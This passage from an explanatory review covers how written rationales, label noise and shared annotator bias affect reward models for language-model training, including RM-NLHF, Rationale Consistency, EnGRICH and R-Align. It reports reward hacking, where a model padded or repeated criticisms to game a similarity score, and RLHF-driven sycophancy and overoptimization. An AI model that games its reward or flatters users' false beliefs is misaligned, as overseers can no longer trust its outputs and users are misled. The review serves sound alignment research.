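Wang and colleagues removed the option of a tie, hoping people would read more closely, but that is a different intervention from asking for reasons. Wu suggests that writing a justification could either make people engage more deeply or pressure them to produce an answer regardless. Everyone in Wu's experiment had to write justifications, so we can't tell from the results which effect is stronger.

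Justifications can also help supervisors find careless annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) requested them for 28 per cent of annotations in its main collection phase. The project removed more than 350 annotators for repeatedly giving poor feedback, pasting text, appearing to use AI tools, or failing attention tests or other checks. Removing careless people could improve the data even if writing justifications had no effect on those who remained, so better data from such a project wouldn't prove that writing them makes people careful.

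A controlled test would randomly assign annotators to choose between two answers without giving a reason, to give a reason after choosing, or to write about both answers before choosing. All three groups would judge the same outputs, whose flaws experts had already identified, and researchers would compare the accuracy of each group's labels. A fourth group would get extra time but not write, because any improvement might come just from spending longer on the task.

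The test would need about 1,100 independent judgements in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75 to 80 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It would need more if each annotator judged many pairs, since one person's judgements tend to share the same weaknesses.

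## Whether written reasons improve a reward model

A justification can describe an output correctly even if it misstates why the annotator chose that output, so it could still teach a reward model something. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used justifications in the most direct way, by training a model to write the ones in HelpSteer2-Preference. That model scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a model trained only to name the better response scored 90.0.

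Several methods from 2026 have the reward model write its own critique and reward it for giving the same reasons as the annotators. The papers introducing these methods report accuracy gains of roughly two to six points over training on labels alone.

### Learning to write the justification

The NVIDIA researchers started with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scores 84.0 without further training. They gave it a prompt and two responses and trained it to reproduce the annotator's reasons, followed by a closing sentence such as "@Response 1 is better than @Response 2". They used 6,766 training pairs with up to three justifications each, plus a copy of every pair with the responses swapped. They then changed one part of this method at a time.

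| Training text | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasons and verdict sentence | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| The same, with one justification per pair | 86.1 | 96.1 | 71.7 | 89.5 | 87.2 |
| The same, without swapped copies | 86.8 | 95.8 | 76.1 | 89.5 | 86.0 |
| Verdict sentence only | 88.4 | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
| Response number only | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |

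The reasons account for little of the gap. Removing them but keeping the verdict sentence raised the overall score by only 0.3, while replacing that sentence with a bare number raised it by another 1.6. The reasons may even have helped on Chat-Hard, which tests the choice between a good general answer and an excellent one. Wang and colleagues consider this category the closest to their training data. Most of the overall loss came from the Reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and code. A difference of two or three points in one category could be chance, but the table is more consistent with the reasons not helping than with their doing harm.

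Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can work out why one response is better more effectively on its own than from people's explanations. They warn that a larger or more structured data set might give a different result, because theirs was small and covered general topics, and annotators could write freely.

The way annotators wrote may be part of the problem. In 57.6 per cent of cases they stated the verdict only in the opening sentence and then defended it. The researchers moved the verdict to the end so that the model would give reasons before judging, but reasons written to defend a verdict don't always work as an argument for it. In one example from the guidelines, the annotator writes that both responses are correct but "the style and formatting of the better response is preferred", which doesn't identify the better response unless the verdict comes first.

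Imitation also draws most of its training signal from wording. The loss averages $-\log p$ over the tokens in a text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave each token. If a justification has 100 tokens and only one settles which response won, the other 99 terms are about phrasing. This can't be the full explanation, though, because the much shorter verdict sentence did almost as badly as the complete text.

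### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

The alternative is to check the content of the model's critiques and leave the wording to the model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* introduced a method of this kind, called RM-NLHF, to address its finding that models often choose the right response for poor reasons. The paper compared models' critiques with the human critiques in the HelpSteer3 validation set. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged a pair correctly, its critique was flawed 26 per cent of the time. The figure was 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for RM-R1, a specialised reward model with 7 billion parameters. This mismatch was very rare in mathematics, where a bad derivation seldom leads to the right answer.

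In one example, the model compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It labeled both factually correct and ranked Response A higher for its structure. The annotator also preferred A, but because B contained historical errors.

RM-NLHF needed an automatic way to recognise good critiques before it could reward them. It tested how often language models matched hand-assigned labels of "correct" or "incorrect" on 49 model-written critiques.

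| Model checking the critique | Agreement when it judged the critique directly (%) | Agreement when it compared core points with a human critique (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.0 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.5 | 73.5 |

They chose GPT-5-mini with the human critique because it was much cheaper than Gemini. It agreed with them on 42 of the 49 critiques. With so few examples, its true agreement rate could plausibly be between 73 and 93 per cent.

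GPT-5-mini extracts the core points from both critiques and ignores minor complaints. Precision $P$ is the share of the model's points that also appear in the human critique, and recall $R_h$ is the share of the human points that the model made. The similarity score combines them as $F_1=2PR_h/(P+R_h)$. The reward for a critique and its verdict is then

$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the format is invalid}\\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong}\\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1\le 0.5\\ 1+\lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1>0.5\end{cases}$$

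where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the value of a good critique.

Suppose the annotator made three core points and the model makes four. If two points match, precision is 1/2, recall is 2/3 and $F_1$ is about 0.57, so the critique earns the extra credit. If only one matches, $F_1$ is about 0.29 and the critique doesn't earn it.

The extra credit matters most for pairs that the model already judges correctly. Training samples eight critiques for each pair and reinforces those that earn more than the average of the eight. If all eight reach the right verdict, an outcome reward gives each a 1, and the model learns nothing from the pair. If $\lambda=1$ and three of them also pass the similarity test, those three earn 2 and the average is 1.375. Training then makes those three more likely and the other five less likely.

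The model learned to exploit the score. When the researchers rewarded recall alone, it tried to match the human criticisms by writing too many of its own. Under $F_1$ it eventually began repeating the same criticism, so they revised GPT-5-mini's instructions to have it check for repetition first.

People had written critiques for only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs. For the rest, a second model called MetaRM, trained on the pairs with human critiques, predicts the reward from the two responses and the reward model's critique. MetaRM has to keep learning throughout training because the critiques it scores change as the reward model improves. A frozen version gradually became less accurate.

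In an earlier experiment, the researchers kept the human critiques for half of the HelpSteer3 pairs and used MetaRM to supply the rest. This worked about as well as using human critiques for every pair. Rewarding critiques on one half and only verdicts on the other did worse than ignoring the critiques. The researchers attribute this to conflicting signals.

For the 7-billion-parameter version of RM-NLHF, the published average over seven benchmarks is 64.8 per cent, but the seven scores average 63.4. The same model without the process reward averaged 61.6. The gain from the process reward is therefore 1.9 points, compared with 3.2 using the published averages.

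A larger difference appeared when the researchers used the two reward models for best-of-N selection on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems. The language model that wrote the programs solved 77.1 per cent of the problems with a single attempt. As the number of attempts rose from two to eight, the success rate fell from 76.3 to 75.0 per cent with the reward model trained only on verdicts, but rose from 77.0 to 86.0 per cent with RM-NLHF. On a mathematics benchmark, RM-NLHF's advantage with eight attempts was much smaller, at 1.6 points.

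The researchers also used each reward model to train a language model. Four other models judged the answers, preferring those from RM-NLHF training in 52 per cent of comparisons and those from outcome-only training in 39 per cent. The preferred answers were shorter on average, so length doesn't explain the result.

### Matching reasons one by one

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) from Alibaba's Qwen team compare critiques with human reasons more strictly, using a measure they call Rationale Consistency. GPT-5 first splits each HelpSteer3 annotator's text into separate reasons, removing duplicates and generic or subjective remarks. The benchmark includes only examples with three to seven reasons.

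They inspected 93 of these lists and found that the lists reflected what the annotators had written. They compared the lists with the annotators' text, not with the outputs, so a specific but false criticism could pass the filtering.

Another language model then matches the reward model's reasons with the human ones. Each reason can match at most one from the other list, so a broad complaint such as "Response A ignores the instructions" can't count as several points. Rationale Consistency is the total matching score divided by the number of human reasons, averaged over the examples.

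In one test, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the response that annotators preferred. The annotators' text yielded four reasons, and o3 gave three of them, including that the other response never named the product. o3-mini gave none of the four. It cited the preferred response's emojis and its claim to be within the limit, without checking that claim.

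The best models scored only about 0.4 on the whole benchmark. Part of the shortfall arises because models could list only five reasons, while some annotators gave seven. Some of it may come from models making valid points that no annotator made.

For training, the Qwen researchers reward a model for putting matching reasons near the top of its list. Let $h$ be the number of human reasons, let $I_k$ be 1 if the model's $k$th reason has a match and 0 otherwise, and let $P_k$ be the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. The reward is

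$$R=\text{outcome}\times\frac{1}{h}\sum_k P_k I_k,$$

where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose there are three human reasons, and a model with the right verdict lists four, of which the first and third match. It earns $(1+2/3)/3\approx0.56$. If the same two reasons came third and fourth, it would earn $(1/3+2/4)/3\approx0.28$.

A correct verdict with no matching reasons gets no reward under this rule, while RM-NLHF would still give it a reward of 1. Wang and colleagues at Qwen also tried rewarding only the reasons, but the model began giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

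They trained two models on HelpSteer3 under each kind of reward and kept the rest of the procedure the same. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices subtle errors despite differences in style, and JudgeBench consists of difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

| Model | Reward | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
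| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

During training, both kinds of reward produced nearly the same verdict accuracy, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed how much the critiques differed. Before training, 18 per cent of the reasons praised one response without comparing it to the other. Training on verdicts alone raised this to 62 per cent, evidently because the model learned that it could choose a response first and then praise it. Training on both verdicts and reasons cut it to 0.05 per cent.

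When the researchers used the larger reward models to train a language model, the version with reasons scored 69.1 on creative writing, compared with 62.0 for the version without them. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1, but the margins of error overlap.

### Stretching 12,000 critiques over 60,000 pairs

Rationale Consistency needs a human-written text for every training pair. Li and colleagues' method, EnGRICH, uses critiques for 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs and extends what it learns from them to 48,000 pairs that have only labels. When the verdict is right, the reward also includes a score for how well the critique covers the keypoints.

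The model that writes the keypoints first learns from human critiques, then trains alongside the reward model. On pairs with only a label, it gets a higher reward when critiques with the right verdict score higher on its keypoints than critiques with the wrong one. The label therefore helps determine which keypoints are worth checking, even though nobody has written any for that pair.

EnGRICH also uses keypoints when every sampled critique reaches the wrong verdict, which would normally leave the reward model nothing to learn from. The model receives one of its failed critiques and the keypoints that critique missed or got wrong, then writes a new critique without being given the correct answer. If the new critique reaches the right verdict, it replaces the failed one in training.

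The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks for two starting models. Li and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves.

| Method | Training pairs | Qwen3-4B (%) | Gemma3-12B (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No further training | 0 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Outcome reward only | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Rationale Consistency | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
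| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Imitation again did worse than an outcome reward, and Qwen3-4B scored slightly lower after imitation than with no training. But the outcome reward used five times as many pairs. Comparing imitation with Rationale Consistency is fairer because both used the same 12,000 critiques, and Rationale Consistency scored about 4.5 and 1.4 points higher. This is the most direct comparison available between copying human reasons and checking a model's reasons against them. It is imperfect because Rationale Consistency also rewards the right verdict, and nobody reports how an outcome reward would do on those 12,000 pairs alone.

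In another team's test, RM-NLHF scored only 0.3 points above the outcome reward on Qwen3-4B and 0.2 below it on Gemma3-12B, whereas its developers had measured a gain of 1.9. The two studies used different starting models and training data, and a team testing a rival's method has less reason to tune it carefully. Still, the benefit is fragile, since it mostly disappeared in a new setting.

Li and colleagues also tested the Gemma version of EnGRICH with parts removed. Without the process reward, the average fell from 70.3 to 68.2. When they limited checking to the 12,000 pairs with human critiques and used only verdicts for the rest, it fell to 67.4, the same as with the outcome reward alone. It fell to 66.7 when they stopped training the keypoint writer after it had learned from the human critiques. The human critiques evidently helped only when the system built on them with labels and applied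 the result to every pair. RM-NLHF reports similar trouble from rewarding critiques on only half of its data.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept all 60,000 labels and raised the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000. Accuracy and the quality of the critiques both improved, and some of the gain appeared with only a few critiques.

The improvement also carried over to language models trained with the Gemma reward models. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the language model scored 84.8 per cent before this training. It scored 83.7 after training with the outcome-only reward model and 87.1 after training with EnGRICH.

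### Equal accuracy, opposite results

These results suggest that two reward models can agree with annotators equally often and still differ in how well they train a language model. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found such a case with two existing generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. They measured how often each model chose the right response and how often a right choice came with reasons that didn't match a reference explanation.

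| Benchmark | Measure | Qwen3-14B (%) | RRM-32B (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| HelpSteer3 | Right verdicts | 74.1 | 74.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | Mismatched reasons among right verdicts | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | Right verdicts | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | Mismatched reasons among right verdicts | 20.1 | 36.7 |
| PPE-Preference | Right verdicts | 65.2 | 65.1 |
| PPE-Preference | Mismatched reasons among right verdicts | 36.9 | 62.4 |

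They then used each reward model to train the same language model under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The language model's average score on separate tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the reward model but collapsed with RRM-32B, even though RRM-32B had matched or slightly exceeded Qwen3-14B's accuracy on two of the three benchmarks.

Two reward models can differ in many ways besides their reasons, so this comparison doesn't establish the cause. Lai and colleagues also measured how often each of their reward models gave both the right verdict and matching reasons. On the three benchmarks, this share had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the performance of the resulting language models, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone. These correlations are high, but they seem to come from only about seven reward models, including two they had trained to give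 matching reasons.

The training method, R-Align, gives a reward of 1 only when the verdict is right and the reasons match the reference. With 14-billion-parameter reward models, the language model averaged 61.7 over eight tests with R-Align and 59.4 with an outcome reward. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the averages were 59.7 and 57.6. On HelpSteer3, R-Align improved the reward models' own accuracy by less than a point.

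R-Align offers less support for human-written reasons than it first appears to, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote or edited all the reference explanations. RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference have only labels, so Gemini was told which response was preferred and wrote an explanation. For HelpSteer3, it merged several annotators' comments into one. It was told to accept the annotators' findings as fact unless they plainly contradicted the user's request, to give objective errors more weight than tone, and to discount nitpicking.

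Gemini also judged whether other models' reasons matched its references, and it had the lowest mismatch rate on every benchmark. On HelpSteer3 its rate was 5.6 per cent, compared with 11.7 per cent for the next best model. Gemini may be the best at this task, but it may also favour reasons argued the way it argues. Lai and colleagues had people check 53 of the matching decisions, and Gemini agreed well with them, with an $F_1$ of 0.90. But these people compared critiques with the same references, so they didn't test whether the references were right.

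A different model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the critiques during training, so R-Align is less likely to have merely taught models to match Gemini's preferences. The tests of the language models also included mathematics and programming problems, where success doesn't depend on those preferences. The results are good evidence that a reward model's reasons matter, but they don't show whether people need to write the reasons it learns from.

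### Why checking can work when copying fails

Suppose an annotator writes about the football answers: "Response 1 is better than Response 2. It is a good, clear answer and names the team that won." A model trained to copy this has to predict every word, including "good, clear answer", which would fit either response. Filtering leaves only the point that Response 1 names the right winner. Training can then reward the reward model for making that point, whatever words it uses and however long it reasons first.

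Training a model to copy written reasons teaches it to produce vague praise, while the filter in Rationale Consistency discards such remarks. The difference matters because vague praise is common. In Wu's choice blindness experiment, more than a third of the justifications that people wrote after their chosen answer was swapped for the other could have applied to either answer.

Checking also doesn't require annotators to know why they made their choice. A true point about the output is a sound standard for judging a critique, even if it didn't influence the annotator's choice.

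Better data might explain part of the change since HelpSteer2-Preference. HelpSteer3 is larger, and its annotators had much stricter instructions, which is the kind of change the NVIDIA researchers said could alter their result. But Li and colleagues' imitation models learned from HelpSteer3 and still did worse than models that checked against the same critiques, so structured writing alone doesn't seem to make imitation work as well.

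### Other explanations for the gains

Each of the 2026 methods puts a strong language model between the annotator's text and the reward. GPT-5-mini selects core points for RM-NLHF, GPT-5 filters reasons for Rationale Consistency, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max turns critiques into keypoints for EnGRICH. The reward model might therefore be learning from the stronger model's judgement about what matters and gaining little from the human text. This is a serious possibility because Gemini wrote the references for most of R-Align's training data without any human reasons to draw on.

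The best evidence that human critiques add useful information is the test with 49 critiques. GPT-5-mini agreed with the researchers on 24 of them when it worked alone and on 42 when it also had the human critique, so the human critiques must have contained something it had missed. This comparison may overstate their value if the researchers consulted them when deciding which model critiques were correct.

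EnGRICH's experiment with zero to 12,000 critiques doesn't isolate the effect of human critiques, although it looks like a better test. Qwen3.7-Max works only on the pairs that have human critiques, so the version with none also lost the stronger model's help. To separate the effect of the critiques from that of the language model, researchers could train one reward model against points extracted from human critiques and another against points that the same language model wrote from the responses and the label. A third could use points that people listed themselves, which would remove the language model's editing.

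People can write such lists. For a separate test of creative writing, the Qwen team had three annotators give their reasons for each of 350 examples as short, specific points. The researchers then removed the examples on which the annotators disagreed, which left only 207, so a training set of this kind would be expensive.

The improvement also doesn't seem to come mainly from learning the habits of one group of annotators. HelpSteer3 supplied both the human critiques and one of the benchmarks, so a reward model that learned its annotators' habits could do well on that benchmark, but most of the improvement was on the others. RM-NLHF's process reward added 2.6 points on HelpSteer3 and an average of 1.7 on the other six benchmarks. EnGRICH beat the outcome reward by 1.9 points on HelpSteer3 with both starting models, and by averages of 3.5 and 3.0 on the others. Rationale Consistency made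 its largest gains on JudgeBench, where answers can be verified without asking anyone's preference.

The reasons transfer less well than the verdicts. Rationale Consistency training increased the share of human reasons that a model recovered. On HelpSteer3, the share rose from 25 to 37 per cent, but on creative writing, where different annotators supplied the reasons, it rose only from 24 to 25 per cent. Training on verdicts alone lowered the creative writing figure to 17 per cent, so the main benefit of Rationale Consistency training outside HelpSteer3 was to prevent a decline.

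Reasons may also help regardless of their content, by constraining what the reward model learns. Developers often regularise a model by adding a term to the loss that discourages extreme or erratic solutions. Having to predict reasons as well as preferences could have a similar effect on a small model trained on little data.

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, designed a comparison that can separate these effects. People compared 350 pairs of clips of a simulated robot driving around obstacles, and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness" for each choice. A small neural network learned to predict both the preference and the ticked reasons by minimising

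$$L=L_{\text{preference}}+0.2\,L_{\text{reason}}+0.001\,L_{\text{regularisation}}.$$

The last term, regularisation, penalises large rewards and sudden changes in reward from one step to the next. Nayak and colleagues trained four versions of the network, with and without each of the two extra terms. If regularisation alone improved the network as much as the reasons did, the annotators' ticks might have contributed stability and no useful information.

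Their headline result compares having human feedback with having none, so it doesn't show whether written reasons improve the reward model. The robot reached its goal in 67.5 per cent of runs when it trained on the task's own reward and in 77.5 per cent when the learned human reward was added. Validation used only about 35 of the 350 comparisons, so one comparison changes a version's accuracy by almost three percentage points, and small differences between the four versions would mean little.

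The language-model studies have no equivalent control, though one would be easy to add. Researchers could train a version of RM-NLHF that gives the extra credit to randomly chosen critiques with the right verdict, at the same rate as the real method. If this version improved as much as the real one, the content of the human reasons couldn't be the cause. This is plausible, since the RM-NLHF paper notes that even spurious rewards sometimes improve Qwen2.5 models.

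## How errors in descriptions pass into rankings and rewards

The methods that train on written reasons also depend on preference labels, some of which are wrong. The harm depends on whether these errors are random or systematic. Collecting more labels averages out random errors but reinforces systematic ones in the reward model.

### Random flips and a shared bias

Suppose annotators who read carefully would prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, but a slip of the mouse flips each label with probability $e$. The labels then favour A with probability

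$$p'=(1-e)p+e(1-p)=e+(1-2e)p.$$

With $p=0.8$ and a flip rate of $e=0.2$, the probability that A is labeled the winner is 0.68, so A still wins. A Bradley-Terry model turns this probability into a score gap equal to the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the flips reduce that gap from 1.39 to 0.75. If the flip rate is the same for every pair and below one half, flips make the order of two answers harder to detect but never reverse it. A's lead over an even split shrinks from 0.30 to 0.18, so a developer needs about $(0.30/0.18)^2\approx2.8$ times as many labels to be equally sure of the order.

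Flips also shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. At the same flip rate, a near-certain preference of 0.99 shows up as 0.79, and the reward gap falls from 4.60 to 1.35. A slight preference of 0.55 shows up as 0.53, and the gap falls from 0.20 to 0.12. The reward model can still rank the answers, but it becomes worse at telling a disastrous answer from a mediocre one.

A bias that annotators share can reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose one answer is wrong but confident, the other is right but plainly worded, and annotators would choose the wrong one 38 per cent of the time without the bias (log-odds of −0.5). If the confident tone adds 0.8 to every annotator's log-odds, they rise to +0.3, and 57 per cent of labels favour the wrong answer. The wrong answer then wins the majority about 92 per cent of the time with 100 labels, and almost always with 1,000. The labels alone don't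 reveal the bias, because a mild, genuine preference would also produce a steady 57 per cent.

The 0.8 is made up, but an effect of tone is realistic, since Hosking's crowd workers missed more errors when an answer sounded authoritative. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats shifts in the annotators' own state as a separate source of preference bias, which a reward model can learn and later training can amplify.

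Rankings can go wrong in the same way without any training. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), response length systematically affects people's preferences, and controlling for it substantially reorders language model rankings based on crowdsourced votes.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a shared bias reaches the reward. Their subject is sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. For a given prompt, they take every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer and average the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing one:

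$$B=\text{average of }\ln\frac{P(\text{agreeing answer preferred})}{P(\text{correcting answer preferred})}.$$

If the reward model can fit the annotators' preferences exactly, it scores agreement higher on average if and only if $B$ is positive. The proof already assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more of them cannot change this result.

Because $B$ averages log-odds, its sign can differ from the preference in most pairs. For example, annotators comparing one correcting answer with ten agreeing answers might prefer each of nine agreeing answers 60 per cent of the time, but the tenth, which is dangerous, only 1 per cent of the time. The average is $(9\times0.41-4.60)/10\approx-0.09$, so the correction's reward is slightly higher than the average reward of the agreeing answers. The nine milder agreeing answers still score higher than the correction, so a system that picks the highest-scoring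 answer will pick one of them.

Shapira and colleagues also looked for such gaps in public reward models. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had a language model write 64 responses endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the endorsements had the higher average score. The experiment shows that the bias is common in reward models, but it doesn't trace it to particular labels.

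### What happened when Wu flipped the labels

Wu, who ran the experiment with swapped answers, also deliberately flipped 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent of the labels in a training set of 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF. At each rate, Wu trained two Bradley-Terry reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), using several random seeds. The test set of 8,552 pairs kept its original labels.

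The reward margin is the average amount by which a model scores the answer annotators chose above the one they rejected. It halved at a flip rate of 16.3 per cent for DeBERTa and 32.6 per cent for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that a model ranks in the same order as the annotators, barely changed at first. The accuracy losses in the table are for DeBERTa.

| Labels flipped (%) | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Correlation between score and length |
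|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 17.4 | 0.15 |

The formula for random flips predicts the contrast between margin and accuracy that Wu presents as a hidden failure. Accuracy depends only on the order of two scores, which random flips preserve, while the margin depends on the gap between them. Under the formula, the margin halves at a flip rate of 22 per cent for a pair with $p=0.8$, and never above 25 per cent for any pair. DeBERTa fits this reasonably well, but Gemma, at 32.6 per cent, does not. Gemma's figure is less certain because it comes from a fitted curve, as Wu tested no rates between 30 and 50 per cent. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more corruption.

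At 10 per cent corruption, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but the model reversed about 11 per cent of the clean model's preferences. About 6 per cent of pairs must therefore have gone from right to wrong and 5 per cent from wrong to right. Some of these reversals would happen between any two separately trained models, so the flipped labels aren't responsible for all of them.

These flips come on top of errors already in the data. The researchers who built HH-RLHF agreed with its annotators about 63 per cent of the time, from which Wu infers that 10 to 15 per cent of the labels were already wrong. The share could be higher. If researchers and annotators made independent errors at the same rate, 63 per cent agreement would imply that each was wrong about a quarter of the time, although some of the disagreement must be about taste, where neither side is wrong. Wu's "clean" model was therefore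 also trained on some wrong labels, though nobody had corrupted them on purpose.

The growing link between reward scores and answer length is more worrying, because it means that random errors in the labels produce a systematic bias in the model. At a 50 per cent error rate, the labels contain no information about quality or length, yet the model still tends to rank longer answers higher. The ordinary correlation between score and length falls because the scores bunch together, but the rank correlation, which depends only on order, reaches 0.39. A network probably learns to use length easily even when the labels contain little information about quality.

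Reward models can also favour superficial features more than people do, even when nobody has tampered with the labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested a set of these features and found that, on average, they correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of trained models but at −0.12 with people's. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of evaluations.

Wu then flipped the labels on either the 30 per cent of pairs with the largest margins or the 30 per cent with the smallest. Flipping the clear pairs left the reward signal largely intact, but flipping the close ones nearly destroyed it in both models. With the close pairs flipped, DeBERTa reversed 40 per cent of the clean model's preferences, nearly as many as when half of all labels were flipped at random. This matters because people are most likely to make mistakes on close pairs.

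Wu's explanation, that close pairs supply most of the learning signal, can't fully account for the difference, because under the Bradley-Terry loss a flip changes the push on the score gap by the same amount for any pair. For a pair with no gap, a push of 0.5 in one direction becomes 0.5 in the other. For a pair with a three-point gap, a push of 0.05 becomes 0.95 in the wrong direction, which is also a change of 1. If anything, reversing the clearest pairs should do more harm, so the result needs repeating. Wu also reversed every pair in the selected group, whereas annotators who can't decide would get about half of them right by guessing.

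### Rising scores, flat quality

Wu used best-of-N selection to test whether corrupted reward models choose worse answers. A language model generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model then selected the answer it scored highest from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64, and the clean reward model scored the selected answers.

With uncorrupted labels, selection raised the clean model's score by up to 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased, and at 50 per cent it was practically zero, so choosing with the reward model was no better than choosing at random. Yet every reward model, including the one trained on random labels, gave higher scores to the outputs it selected as N grew.

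The winning score in best-of-N selection tends to rise with N, because the highest of 64 scores is usually larger than the highest of four. If a reward model's scores follow a bell curve, the winner of four is on average about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean and the winner of 64 about 2.3, even if the scores have nothing to do with quality. A rise in reward during best-of-N selection therefore shows that the selection is working as programmed, but not that the outputs are better.

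The clean model's scores are a weak proxy for true quality, since it learned from the same annotators and its scores also correlate with length. If those annotators favoured confident wrong answers, the clean model would also score such answers highly, including when a corrupted model chose them. Wu's test measures the damage from the added flips but cannot detect existing bias. It also doesn't show how bad the results would be after full reinforcement learning, which Wu did not run.

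In practice, developers don't have even this much of a reference. They usually measure accuracy on labelled pairs held back from training, but the same annotators labelled those pairs, so a reward model that has learned their bias can score higher than one that hasn't. In the earlier example, 57 per cent of labels favour the confident wrong answer. A model that prefers that answer agrees with 57 per cent of the held-back labels on that pair, while one that prefers the right answer agrees with only 43 per cent.

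Some tests do expose random corruption, if a clean model is available for comparison. Wu used McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same pairs and counts only those that one gets right and the other wrong. At 10 per cent corruption, the figures above imply about 520 pairs that only the clean model got right and 445 that only the corrupted one did. A difference of 75 among 965 disagreements is close to the limit of what the test can detect. The test flagged the corruption in 64 per cent of comparisons at this level, and in all of them at 20 per cent and above.

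A developer can't detect the corruption from the smaller margins alone. An average margin of 0.6 could come from good labels on closely matched answers or bad labels on very unequal ones, and telling which requires a model trained on trustworthy labels of the same pairs. Wu's most sensitive test compared groups of five models trained with different seeds, to separate the effect of the labels from random variation between training runs. It detected corruption at every level, but it requires several times as much training, and Wu notes that developers in standard deployment have neither several models nor a known-clean one.

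### Why optimisation finds the errors

A reward model can correctly score nearly all the answers it is normally given and still train a language model badly, because training favors high-scoring answers. Each score can be treated as the answer's quality plus an error. The errors may average zero over ordinary answers, but positive errors are more common among the highest-scoring ones, since an overrated answer is more likely to reach the top.

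Suppose 20 per cent of a language model's answers to some question are confident and wrong, and the biased reward model scores all of them above the plain, correct ones. Best-of-N selection then returns a wrong answer whenever the sample contains at least one. The probability of this is $1-0.8^N$, which is 20 per cent for one answer, 59 per cent for four and 97 per cent for sixteen. The size of the score gap does not matter, because selection uses only the order of the scores.

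In reinforcement learning, the gap does matter, because strong optimisation can make a bias that is barely visible in the labels dominate the finished model. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Under ideal conditions, training then multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{kr}$ and rescales the total to 1, where $r$ is the reward and $k$ is the strength of optimisation. If confident wrong answers earn 0.3 more reward than the other answers, their share rises from 20 per cent to 25 per cent at $k=1$ and to 83 per cent at $k=10$.

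Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction by scoring another language model's answers with the reward model and dividing their prompts by whether it favoured agreement or correction. Increasing N amplified these tendencies, making the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction.

The standard measurements of this effect come from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labels by using a large reward model in place of annotators and treating its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of these, and optimised a language model against each smaller model. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

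For best-of-N selection, a simple curve fits the gold score:

$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data both delayed the decline in quality, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

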